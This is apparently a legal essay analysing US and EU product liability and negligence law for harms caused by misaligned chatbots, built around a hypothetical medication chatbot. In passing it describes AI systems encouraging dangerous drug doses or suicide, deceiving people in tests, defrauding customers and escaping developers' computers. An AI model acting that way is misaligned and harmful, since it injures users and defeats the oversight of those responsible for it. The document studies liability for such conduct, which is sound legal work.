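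But identical products can all have the same manufacturing defect. If a supplier sends a drug company the wrong powder, every tablet in the batch is the same and departs from the formula. The claimant will find it harder to identify a model's equivalent of the formula. Nobody chose the model's parameters in advance, so there is no correct set to compare them with.

A claimant could try to avoid this by treating each reply as a separate item, like a bottle on a production line. Then 99,999 items meet the standard and one doesn't. But a reply consists of words, and the court in Garcia excluded "ideas or expressions" from product liability, so the defect would no longer be in a product.

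### When the training data is wrong

Herbosch's more limited way of bringing AI under the strict rule depends on how one defines the product. On a broad definition, the product includes the training process and the underlying model as well as the finished parameters, so training is part of the design. On a narrow definition, the product is only the parameters and the operations that turn a question into an answer. Training data then looks like a manufacturing input, and bad data looks like bad material in a factory.

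He argues that courts should classify poor training data, or even inadequate training in general, as a manufacturing defect. This would change the law, and he acknowledges that no established case law supports it. Under current law as he describes it, harmful outputs that result from AI's inherent imperfection generally count as design defects, so a developer that behaved reasonably isn't liable. The loss then often falls on the victim or the deployer, which he considers inefficient. He would make developers strictly liable for most harm, except where a deployer knowingly accepted the risk or the system brings large benefits to the wider public.

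His narrower proposal works well for some failures of the medication chatbot. Suppose the developer meant to train it on current dosage guidelines, but a corrupted file replaced milligrams with grams in some entries. The developer can say what the file should have contained, and an expert can compare that with the actual file. The chatbot departed from the developer's plan, much like the tablets with the wrong powder, so it makes sense to hold the developer liable however careful its staff were.

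Suppose all the data were correct and the chatbot still learned to encourage patients to change their dose when they sounded determined to do so. This case is much closer to the unsolved alignment problem, and there is no faulty input to find. Herbosch's wider category of "inadequate training" might cover it, but a court would need a standard for adequacy. If the standard is what a reasonable developer would have done, the test is no longer strict. If it is whatever training would have produced a safe model, the court is again treating the intended result as the intended design. The strict rule therefore fits misalignment with an ordinary, traceable cause much better than misalignment that researchers can't explain.

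### The medication chatbot's bill

For most failures, then, the claimant will have to rely on the design tests. The medication chatbot's 10 injuries a year, at $200,000 each, come to $2 million. The filter would cost $1 million a year and prevent $1.5 million of that harm, leaving society $500,000 a year better off.

On these figures the filter is a reasonable alternative design. The company could object that it would also block some useful answers, and that loss belongs in the calculation. Even if the filter wrongly stopped 1% of the chatbot's 10 million conversations a year, or 100,000, it would still be worth installing as long as each interruption cost the patient less than $5. The company could also argue that the chatbot was reasonably safe without the filter, but it would struggle to persuade a jury after rejecting a filter that would have cost less than the injuries it prevented.

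Labelling all ten injuries alignment failures doesn't affect this $1.5 million, because the filter works without anyone understanding why the model goes wrong. The company may still be right that each reply departed from what it intended.

That leaves $500,000 of harm that nobody knows how to prevent, an average of two or three injuries a year. Here the label does refer to something that matters in law, the absence of a safer design for the model. But courts may also consider products without AI, so the patients could argue that the company should have sent every question about medication to a pharmacist. Spread over 10 million conversations, the remaining harm comes to five cents each, and a pharmacist would cost more than that. But if almost all the remaining danger lay in an identifiable 1 per cent of conversations, the company could spend up to $5 on each of those before the precaution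 cost more than the harm. The company therefore has to show that it can't train the danger out of the model and also answer the argument that it should have kept the model away from certain conversations.

The amount the company owes depends far more on the legal category than on the word it uses for the failure:

| If the court treats the chatbot as | Annual liability without the filter | Possible effect of the alignment label |
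|---|---|---|
| a service | None under product law, though patients can still claim negligence | Helps the company if it makes the complaint sound like one about words |
| a product with a manufacturing defect | $2 million | Hurts the company, because it admits a departure from what was intended |
| a product with a design defect under the risk-utility test | $1.5 million | None on this sum; the other $500,000 depends on whether any safer design was feasible |
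| a product with a design defect under the consumer-expectations test | Up to $2 million | Helps the company only if it lowered what patients reasonably expected |

These sums assume that a court can tell which injuries the filter would have prevented. If the company has kept its logs, an expert can run the ten conversations through the filter and see which replies it would have blocked. Seven or eight patients would then win under the risk-utility test and the others would lose. Without the logs, every patient can say the filter had a 75 per cent chance of preventing her injury. American civil courts require only that a cause be more likely than not, so if a judge accepted the statistic as proof, all ten would win. The company would pay the full $2 million, including $500,000 for injuries that nobody knew how to prevent.

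## Is "nobody knows how to fix it" a defence?

Even with the known filter installed, the medication chatbot would injure two or three people a year, at a cost of $500,000, and nobody knows how to prevent those injuries. If the company calls these injuries alignment failures, it could mean that nobody knew the danger existed, as asbestos manufacturers said of the insulation they sold before the 1960s. It could mean that people knew some items were dangerous but couldn't tell which, as with donated blood before hepatitis C tests existed. Or it could mean that people knew about the danger but couldn't remove it, as with the early rabies vaccine.

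Of these excuses, courts accept ignorance of the danger most readily, but a company that calls a failure an alignment problem has already admitted that its field knew of the danger. It can more truthfully say that it couldn't tell which conversation would go wrong, or that it couldn't train the danger out of the model.

### Dangers that nobody knew about

In American law, the "state-of-the-art defence" is the argument that no knowledge or technique available at the time could have revealed or removed the danger. But under the model jury instructions in New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-4 Design Defect — Defenses* (1999), a product that meets industry standards can still be defective, so a developer can't defend its chatbot just by showing that every rival's chatbot has the same fault.

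The best-known ruling against the defence is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers and widows had sued asbestos companies for selling insulation without warnings. The companies replied that, until the 1960s, American doctors thought asbestos endangered only workers in textile mills, who breathed far more of the dust. A Texas judge had found that the industry could have known of the wider danger by the mid-1930s, but the New Jersey court assumed for the sake of argument that the companies were right and still rejected the defence. "Essentially, state-of-the-art is a negligence defense," the judges wrote, because it only explains why a company was not to blame, and strict liability does not depend on blame.

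The court also had practical reasons besides the usual one that manufacturers can spread their losses. Juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered in a given year. The state of the art also depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so excusing a company for its ignorance gives it less reason to look for dangers. This applies strongly to alignment, because the companies that sell the leading models also decide how many of their researchers work on making those models safe.

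But Beshada now matters little outside asbestos cases. Two years after that decision, in the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Feldman v Lederle*, a drug company said that when it wrote its warnings, it hadn't known its antibiotic could discolour teeth. The court restricted Beshada to its own circumstances and let drug companies argue that a danger was unknowable. It made them prove this, though, because they are the experts, often test their own products and profit from selling them.

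In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California chose the more common American rule. It decided that in cases about missing warnings, juries should hear evidence that a risk was, in the court's words, "neither known nor knowable" by the science of the time. Otherwise, the court feared, a manufacturer would become "the virtual insurer of its product's safe use". Justice Broussard agreed but stressed how narrow the ruling was.

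Anderson binds the San Francisco court hearing the suits against OpenAI. But it is little help to a company that knew about a danger and kept quiet, because Beshada and Anderson differ only over dangers that nobody could have known about. A chatbot company's own alignment research may be the best evidence that it knew about a danger.

The company could reply that it knew models sometimes give bad advice, but not that this one would encourage patients to take dangerous doses. The strength of that reply depends on how much testing the company could have done. If one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, the chance of seeing no dangerous reply in *n* test conversations is (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*. The company would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Its model has that many conversations with patients in eleven days. The company might miss the danger before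 launch, but it will soon find it afterwards if it checks its logs properly.

### Dangers that nobody can remove

Much of American strict product liability comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965. One of its explanatory comments, comment k, covers "unavoidably unsafe products", which nobody can make safe for their ordinary use in the present state of knowledge. The main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which quite often caused serious harm. Doctors were still right to use it because rabies kills. Under comment k, such a product is not defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly and includes proper directions and warnings.

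This is the nearest American common law comes to accepting "nobody knows how to fix it" as a defence. The drafters insisted on warnings because the excuse covers only what the manufacturer can't avoid, and a manufacturer can warn people even if it can't remove the danger. The rabies vaccine is worth its risk to someone bitten by a rabid dog but not to someone scratched by a healthy pet, and a doctor needs to know what harm the vaccine may do to decide who should get it. In Beshada, the Supreme Court of New Jersey compared warnings to seatbelts, which make a car safer without making it less useful.

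Drug makers can therefore still be liable even where comment k protects the design of their drugs. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), the Supreme Court of California allowed a patient to sue a manufacturer in strict liability for failing to warn of dangers that it knew about or that science could reasonably have revealed.

Courts have applied comment k mainly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. The chatbot company could ask for the same treatment, but it would have to show that the chatbot's benefits justify the danger. That is harder for a product that saves a call to the pharmacist than for one that prevents a fatal disease. Drug warnings also usually go to a doctor, who can weigh them for a particular patient. The chatbot talks to patients directly, so the company would have to write a warning that ordinary patients can use. The company can't predict when the chatbot will encourage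 a dangerous dose, but it could tell patients that this occasionally happens and that they should check any change with a pharmacist.

New Jersey's legislature went further and wrote a defence for unfixable designs into a statute. As the New Jersey Courts explain it, a manufacturer is not liable for a defective design if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. The manufacturer must prove that the technology of the time didn't permit a safer design. If it argues only that a safer design was impractical, the judge shouldn't put this defence to the jury. The defence also doesn't cover products that are egregiously unsafe, have little or no use, and carry risks that users can't be expected to know about or that threaten other people. A useful chatbot is very unlikely to meet all of those conditions.

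The defence then depends largely on what counts as the product's function. The instructions quote an earlier New Jersey ruling, which held that sharp, exposed blades are indispensable to knives but not to lawn mowers. If a company had to send every medication question to a pharmacist, a medication chatbot would have nothing left to do, while a general-purpose chatbot would lose only one of thousands of topics. The New Jersey defence therefore protects the maker of the specialised chatbot more, even though patients are probably more likely to trust that chatbot with their health.

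### Dangers that nobody can detect in time

A chatbot company may also say that it knew some replies would be dangerous but had no way of catching this one. American courts have traditionally rejected that excuse for manufacturing defects, such as the crack in the exploding bottle. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court likewise held that a hospital could be strictly liable for giving a patient blood infected with hepatitis, even if no test could have detected the virus.

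Illinois legislators soon passed a law to protect hospitals, and nearly every American state now has a "blood shield" statute. Many of these statutes exempt hospitals from strict liability by classifying the supply of blood as a service. OpenAI is asking courts to classify ChatGPT as a service too, without a statute to support it.

Directive 85/374, the 1985 law that introduced strict product liability across what is now the European Union, included a development risk defence. A producer escaped liability if it proved that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence did not cover a defect that could be discovered but that nobody knew how to repair.

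Britain's law used softer wording, under which a producer had to show only that producers of similar products couldn't be expected to discover the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this turned strict liability back into negligence. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), the Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission hadn't shown that British courts would misapply the directive. But the court also said that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, whatever the industry's practice, as long as it was accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, gave the example of a discovery published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European producer could hardly be expected to find. Alignment researchers mostly publish in English on the internet, so a developer would have trouble claiming that their work was inaccessible.

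The most relevant European case for AI is probably *A v National Blood Authority*, which the High Court in London decided in 2001. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period they had no way of screening it. The authority argued that the development risk defence applied because nobody could find the defect in a particular bag. Mr Justice Burton rejected this argument and held that once producers know a type of defect exists, they supply the product at their own risk, even if they can't identify the bad items. He also held that the blood was defective, because the public hadn't been told about the risk and was entitled to expect clean blood. He refused to consider whether the authority could have avoided the infections.

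German courts reached a similar result in a different way. In written evidence to the German parliament, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, Wagner (2026) explains that the Federal Court of Justice doesn't allow the defence for manufacturing defects, even though no available quality control can eliminate them. The ruling he cites concerned an exploding bottle of mineral water. He says he knows of no case in forty years in which a German manufacturer used the defence successfully.

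The blood case only partly helps a patient harmed by a chatbot. Burton's answer to the development risk defence still applies, because the company knew that its product would sometimes give dangerous replies. His finding of a defect carries over less easily, because an infected bag differed from the other bags, while every copy of the chatbot is the same. English judges in two later cases about artificial hips, in 2016 and 2018, also rejected his view that avoidability is irrelevant to whether a product is defective. A court that followed them could take into account that nobody knew how to make the chatbot safer.

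A better comparison on that point may be the Court of Justice's 2015 ruling on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators made by Boston Scientific. The ruling allows a court to treat every device in a group as defective if the group has an abnormally high risk of failure, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. A model with a dangerous tendency is more like that group than like a mixture of clean and infected blood. But the court stressed that patients can expect a high level of safety from a device inside their bodies, and most people expect less from a chatbot.

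### The new European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. A chatbot already on the market by then stays under the old rules, though a patient could argue that a heavily retrained model is a new product.

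The directive's definition of a product expressly includes software, so companies can no longer argue that intangible things fall outside it. Under Recital 13, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, courts should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). A company also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

But the same recital excludes information, which could matter a lot for chatbots. In the *Krone* case of 2021, an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. Wagner argues that if a chatbot's equally bad medical advice damaged a patient's health, she would still have no product liability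 claim under the new rules. She would have to rely on other parts of national law.

That reading would remove the medication chatbot from the directive almost entirely. It isn't settled, because recital 13 mainly concerns the content of digital files, such as e-books and media files. Unlike a newspaper, which prints sentences that somebody wrote, a chatbot produces them by running software, and the patient can complain about how that software works. Still, the argument resembles the American exclusion of "ideas or expressions", and it would help the company more than the development risk defence could.

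If the directive does apply, courts deciding whether a product is as safe as people may expect must consider, among other things, any ability to keep learning after it goes on the market. Many chatbots' parameters don't change while patients use them, so that provision may not cover them. Under Recital 32, which is broader, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Recitals guide interpretation and don't create liability by themselves, but this one makes it hard for a developer to defend itself just by saying it didn't expect what its model did.

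The directive also helps patients prove their claims. Once a patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as conversation logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use. If scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely.

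A company that emphasises how little anyone understands its model may therefore help the patient's case. If the developer can't explain why the model encouraged a dangerous dose, she can hardly be expected to. The company can still rebut the presumption, but it would need evidence about the model, which is harder to provide if it has said that nobody understands it.

The development risk defence survives in a narrower form. A company must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, either when it marketed the product or while the product was within its control. A developer that can still supply updates keeps that control. The wording leaves some room for argument about a defect that became discoverable only after launch, but the new reference to the period of control would make little sense if knowledge at launch always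 settled the matter. The chatbot company could discover the danger from its logs within weeks, so the defence would be weak against claims by anyone injured after that.

### Where the new rules apply

The directive doesn't bind companies until member states write it into national law, and many are late. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more countries had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

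Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that the Bundestag has since passed Germany's law, on 8 October, and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't apply the directive itself against a private company. An Austrian patient injured in January could therefore have a harder case than a German patient.

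Member states can also restrict or exclude the development risk defence. Finland has long excluded it, and its draft law continues to do so, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. They list nine countries that are keeping it, including Germany, Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, sometimes with exceptions for particular products. A state that has allowed the defence until now can exclude it only for specific categories of product, and must show that doing so is proportionate and in the public interest.

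Germany already makes such an exception for some products containing genetically modified organisms. Wagner explains that German law makes liability stricter for these products because the risks of genetic engineering are especially hard to predict. A legislator could apply the same reasoning to AI and deny developers the defence because nobody can foresee everything their models will do. Wagner opposes further exceptions, partly because he thinks the defence is already so narrow that it has left no significant gaps.

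### The injuries the filter would miss

The patients whom the filter wouldn't have saved would therefore face quite different cases in different places:

| Claim | Who bears the remaining $500,000 a year? |
|---|---|
| Missing warning, under California's Anderson rule | The company, if a proper warning would have prevented the injuries |
| Unsafe design, under New Jersey's statute | The patients, if the company proves that no feasible design would have prevented the injuries without ruining the chatbot's function |
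| Unsafe design, if a court applies comment k | The patients, if the chatbot's benefits justify the risk and the company gave proper warnings |
| Defective software, under the new European directive | The company, if patients were entitled to expect a safer chatbot |
| Bad advice, if European courts treat it as information | The patients, unless they can recover under other national law |

The American patients' best argument is failure to warn, because they can win on it without showing that anyone knew how to repair the model. They still have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The Supreme Court of New Jersey explained in 2020 that the state's courts presume workers follow adequate warnings unless there is evidence to the contrary, and a patient would want a similar presumption. If the company warns clearly and patients use the chatbot anyway, the lack of a safer design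 becomes a much better defence.

In Europe, the hardest question would be how much safety patients can expect. With the filter installed, the chatbot would injure about one person in every four million conversations. The company could argue that human pharmacists make more mistakes, so nobody is entitled to expect better. It could also cite Wagner, who writes that courts judge a defect by what was possible when the product went on the market, so a safety technology invented later doesn't make the earlier product defective. The patients would answer that the directive requires courts to consider the needs of the intended users, and that people who ask about their medication are often ill, worried or confused. Figures on pharmacists' errors would help the company more than further evidence that alignment is unsolved.

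## What does negligence law make of a risk that is known but unsolved?

If a court treats the medication chatbot as a service, or its advice as information, injured patients will have to rely mainly on negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. It can also cover harm caused by a model that nobody sold, such as one that escapes from its developer's computers.

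The alignment label seems more useful to a company in negligence law than in product law, because negligence requires carelessness and a company can hardly be careless for failing to fix a problem that nobody knows how to fix. But it may still have been careless to deploy the model for use with patients.

### Duty and foreseeability

Companies generally owe a duty of care to anyone they might foreseeably injure, so the chatbot company owes one to its patients. The patients have to show that it could have foreseen this kind of harm, but not the particular conversation. A company that calls dangerous medical advice an alignment problem has more or less conceded that such harm was foreseeable.

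Judges sometimes refuse to recognise a duty because liability would discourage ordinary, useful business. Car dealers, for instance, don't have to check that their customers have valid licences, although some will drive badly. A developer can ask for similar protection when a customer misuses its model, but its case is weaker when the model's own behaviour harms a customer who did nothing wrong. When a court is deciding whether a duty exists, describing a failure as "misalignment" therefore helps the company less than describing it as "misuse".

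The duty also has gaps. Ramakrishnan imagines a carelessly developed AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, and a chatbot that severely distresses a child by talking to him sexually. Existing negligence law would compensate neither victim, because it covers financial loss and emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill these gaps with a new duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things, such as fraud, that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He points out that many developers have already promised governments to guard against such behaviour. He also cites a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank over an employee's fraud, because the bank knew or should have known that this employee was a particular risk. An AI developer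 has an even closer connection to its agent, because it made it. Researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests, so he considers the risk readily foreseeable. If courts accept this argument, research on misalignment will have helped to create a duty that developers don't have today.

### From repair to release

The next step is breach, which judges often explain with a formula from Learned Hand, an American appeals judge. It is careless to leave out a precaution if

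*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of that harm. The company that left out the known filter fails this test, because the filter costs less than the injuries it would prevent.

No known repair would prevent the injuries that the filter would miss, so it is not obvious what to enter as *B*. But a company can still delay the launch, offer the chatbot only to pharmacists, keep it away from the most dangerous drugs, or decide not to release it. The burden of each of these precautions is mostly the benefit that patients would lose. When a fault is unsolved, the question is therefore whether it was reasonable to release the chatbot to these users with these limits, rather than whether the company could have fixed it.

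In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. The club knew that balls could leave the ground, since it had happened about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords ruled for the club because the chance of hitting anyone was so small. But Lord Reid said he would not take into account how difficult the danger was to remove. If people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he wrote, "then it should not be played there at all".

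The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania took a similar approach to a diet drug in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014). It held that a drug company's duty of care can require it to give a warning, strengthen a warning, or take the drug off the market. A company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone".

Lord Reid's remark is a good answer to the claim that an unsolved problem excuses the seller, but the result in *Bolton* is just as relevant. With the filter installed, the medication chatbot very rarely injures anyone. If it also helps many patients take their medicine properly, a jury could easily find that releasing it was reasonable. Releasing the same model as a companion for suicidal teenagers might be unreasonable, even though the gap in scientific knowledge is the same.

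AI developers already limit releases in this way. In 2019 OpenAI at first released only the smallest version of a language model because it was worried about misuse. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some topics. A company can set such limits without solving the underlying problem, which makes it harder to argue that it had no choice.

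### What the rest of the industry does

In negligence, as in product law, a company can't excuse itself just by showing that its rivals' models have the same fault. The usual authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 appeals decision by Learned Hand. Two coal barges under tow sank in a gale off the American east coast. Their tugs had no working radio receivers, so the captains missed the weather reports that led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Hand still ruled against the tugs' owner because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful devices. Industry practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can decide that the whole industry is careless.

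This ruling would help a patient whom the filter could have saved, even if no other chatbot company used one. It is less useful against a fault that nobody can fix, because a tug owner in 1928 could buy a working radio.

The standard of care can rise quickly once some companies adopt a precaution. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now have safeguards that monitor conversations for signs of mental distress. If a distressed user dies, a developer that didn't use such readily available monitoring will find it hard to blame the state of the science.

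### Walters v. OpenAI

*Walters v. OpenAI* is the clearest case in which a known, industry-wide fault seems to have helped a developer. The fault was hallucination, the tendency of language models to present false statements as fact. Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, decided the case in May 2025.

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary that accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation. Judge Cason at first refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons (Haynes Boone, *Defamation in the AI Age*). After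 the parties had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds.

Her first ground was that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order at length. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had received repeated warnings that it might do so again. He also knew that the version he was using had no data recent enough to cover the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false. OpenAI's terms attributed such errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", which is much like attributing them to an unsolved problem.

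The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT when it knew that the model would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI could not run a language model at all without being liable for its mistakes, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". An expert for OpenAI testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucination were "industry-leading". Walters offered no evidence to rebut this, and none about what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Cason also treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. She found that he could not.

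The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, Cason found in her order that OpenAI had used reasonable care because of its warnings and its efforts to "maximize alignment of ChatGPT's output to the user's intent". She credited OpenAI's work on alignment but did not excuse the false statement as an alignment failure. A company that had merely said the problem was unsolved, without working on it or warning anyone, would get little help from her reasoning.

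The ruling helped OpenAI in a way that should worry critics of the label because, as Goldman observes, OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it. *The T.J. Hooper* is meant to prevent this, but a claimant relying on it needs evidence that the whole industry could have done better. An outside brief to the court, reported in Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, suggested a practical way to supply that evidence. The brief argued that knowing about hallucinations in general should not be enough for liability, and that the court should instead look for a design decision that would have prevented the false statements about Walters.

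*Walters* is a poor guide to the medication chatbot in other respects. The one person who read the false statement didn't believe it, and nobody was harmed. Defamation law has special rules on fault to protect free speech, and these don't apply in the same way to a claim by a patient who takes a dangerous dose. The ruling also comes from a single trial court, in a case where the claimant did not challenge the main expert.

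Two other disputes show how little the Walters case resolved. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and Meta settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on whether the company had taken enough care. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI-written search summary that allegedly invented a government lawsuit against it. The company says customers cancelled their contracts as a result. If a claimant has real losses and its customers believed what they read, it avoids two of the three problems that defeated Walters.

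### Would more care have made any difference?

A patient who proves carelessness must also prove that it caused her injury. The alignment label may help a company most here. Suppose the chatbot company carelessly launched its model after barely testing it. If the fault is one that nobody can fix, the company can argue that thorough testing would have left the model just as dangerous, so its carelessness did not cause the injury.

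The patient has to answer that testing would have led the company to change something other than the model. If the company had known how often the chatbot encouraged dangerous doses, it might have printed a clearer warning or launched the chatbot without covering the riskiest drugs. If she can persuade the jury that releasing the chatbot was itself unreasonable, causation is easy to prove, because without the release she would never have had the conversation.

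Sometimes nobody can tell whether a precaution would have helped a particular person. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice. When a doctor's mistake deprives a patient of a chance to recover, some courts award the full loss multiplied by the lost probability. If the missing filter would have stopped three quarters of injuries, each injured patient would get $150,000 of her $200,000 loss. Courts would not have to guess whether the filter would have worked in each conversation, and patients would bear the quarter of the harm that it could not have prevented.

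Herbosch would also hold some users responsible, such as a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and follows its advice without using her own judgement. A patient who has read that "AI can make mistakes" knows much less about the tool's risk than the doctor.

### When the behaviour speaks for itself

Proving breach is expensive. A claimant may need an expert to explain how the developer trained and tested the model, and few such experts are available. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many of the organisations that test models independently. Some probably still own shares in their old employers, and the organisations depend on the developers for access to models. These obstacles reduce the settlement an injured person can get, and may discourage her from suing at all.

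He proposes a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine to deal with this. If a claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case should go to the jury, which should be free to find the developer negligent without further proof of breach. The claimant would still have to prove her injury and its cause, and the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful.

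Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction. In the first, the model does something that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. In the second, it violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or someone else. Both would cover a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, or one that confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to murder him, but neither would cover every mistake. A medical chatbot that invents plainly false medical information has malfunctioned, but one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong has not obviously done so.

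The proposal extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". The rule lets a jury infer negligence from an accident alone if that kind of accident ordinarily results from negligence. Many states have a similar rule for products that malfunction.

A company could object that an unsolved alignment problem undermines this inference. If even the most careful developer's model will occasionally encourage a dangerous dose, a dangerous reply is weak evidence of carelessness. A partial answer follows from Ramakrishnan's reasoning that an egregious malfunction suggests the developer either failed to look for a serious risk or found it and released the model anyway. The second possibility remains even when nobody can repair the model. But releasing the model was negligent only if the risk was too high to justify it, and a jury can learn almost nothing from a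 single bad conversation about how common such conversations are. The developer has those figures, which is a good reason to prefer the stronger version, in which it must produce them or lose the case.

Under such a rule, as with manufacturing defects, a company that called its own model "misaligned" would be helping the claimant.

### Dynamite, tigers and AI

The law doesn't always require proof of carelessness, even when no product is involved. As Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, someone whose neighbour's pet tiger bites off his hand can recover damages no matter how careful the neighbour was. So can someone hit by rubble from blasting. American courts impose strict liability for such "abnormally dangerous" activities.

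Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The older Restatement (Second) lists six factors for courts to weigh, including whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. Under either test, the claim that nobody knows how to make a model safe counts against the company, even though it sounds like an excuse in a negligence case, because it is close to admitting that the danger remains after the company has done everything it reasonably can. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) argues that strict liability is appropriate because developers themselves acknowledge that they don't know what their technology can do.

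The medication chatbot would almost certainly not qualify, because even without the filter it injures people too rarely to be a highly significant risk. The argument is stronger for the most capable models, which might cause harm on a huge scale. Whether those are in common usage depends on how the activity is defined. Weil says training and deploying frontier models clearly isn't common, because it takes enormous computing resources. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make Weil's claim increasingly hard to defend.

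He also notes that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable in this way. Gun makers avoid this liability because courts require the danger to be inherent in the activity, and the danger of guns comes from how people use them. The comparison to gun makers therefore works better for a developer that blames misuse than for one that blames misalignment.

### Weil's case for strict liability

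Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, thinks current law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. He would make liability strict and punitive damages much more widely available.

The second change addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for, the worst of which would leave nobody to sue. Ordinary compensation gives developers too little reason to prevent them. Weil's solution, discussed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), is to let people sue over events that came close to catastrophe. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster and a one in a hundred chance of causing a similar kind of accident that does $100 million of damage. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 million. To make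 the developer pay for that risk through the smaller accident, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the accident happened. Under current law, the claimant would first have to show something like malice or reckless indifference, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

In a newer manuscript, dated July 2026 and quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent. On this view, negligence is about missing precautions, so a court cannot find a company negligent for carrying on a dangerous activity carefully. Economists illustrate this with a driver who takes a longer route for the scenery. He exposes more pedestrians to danger, but no court will call the trip negligent if he drives carefully.

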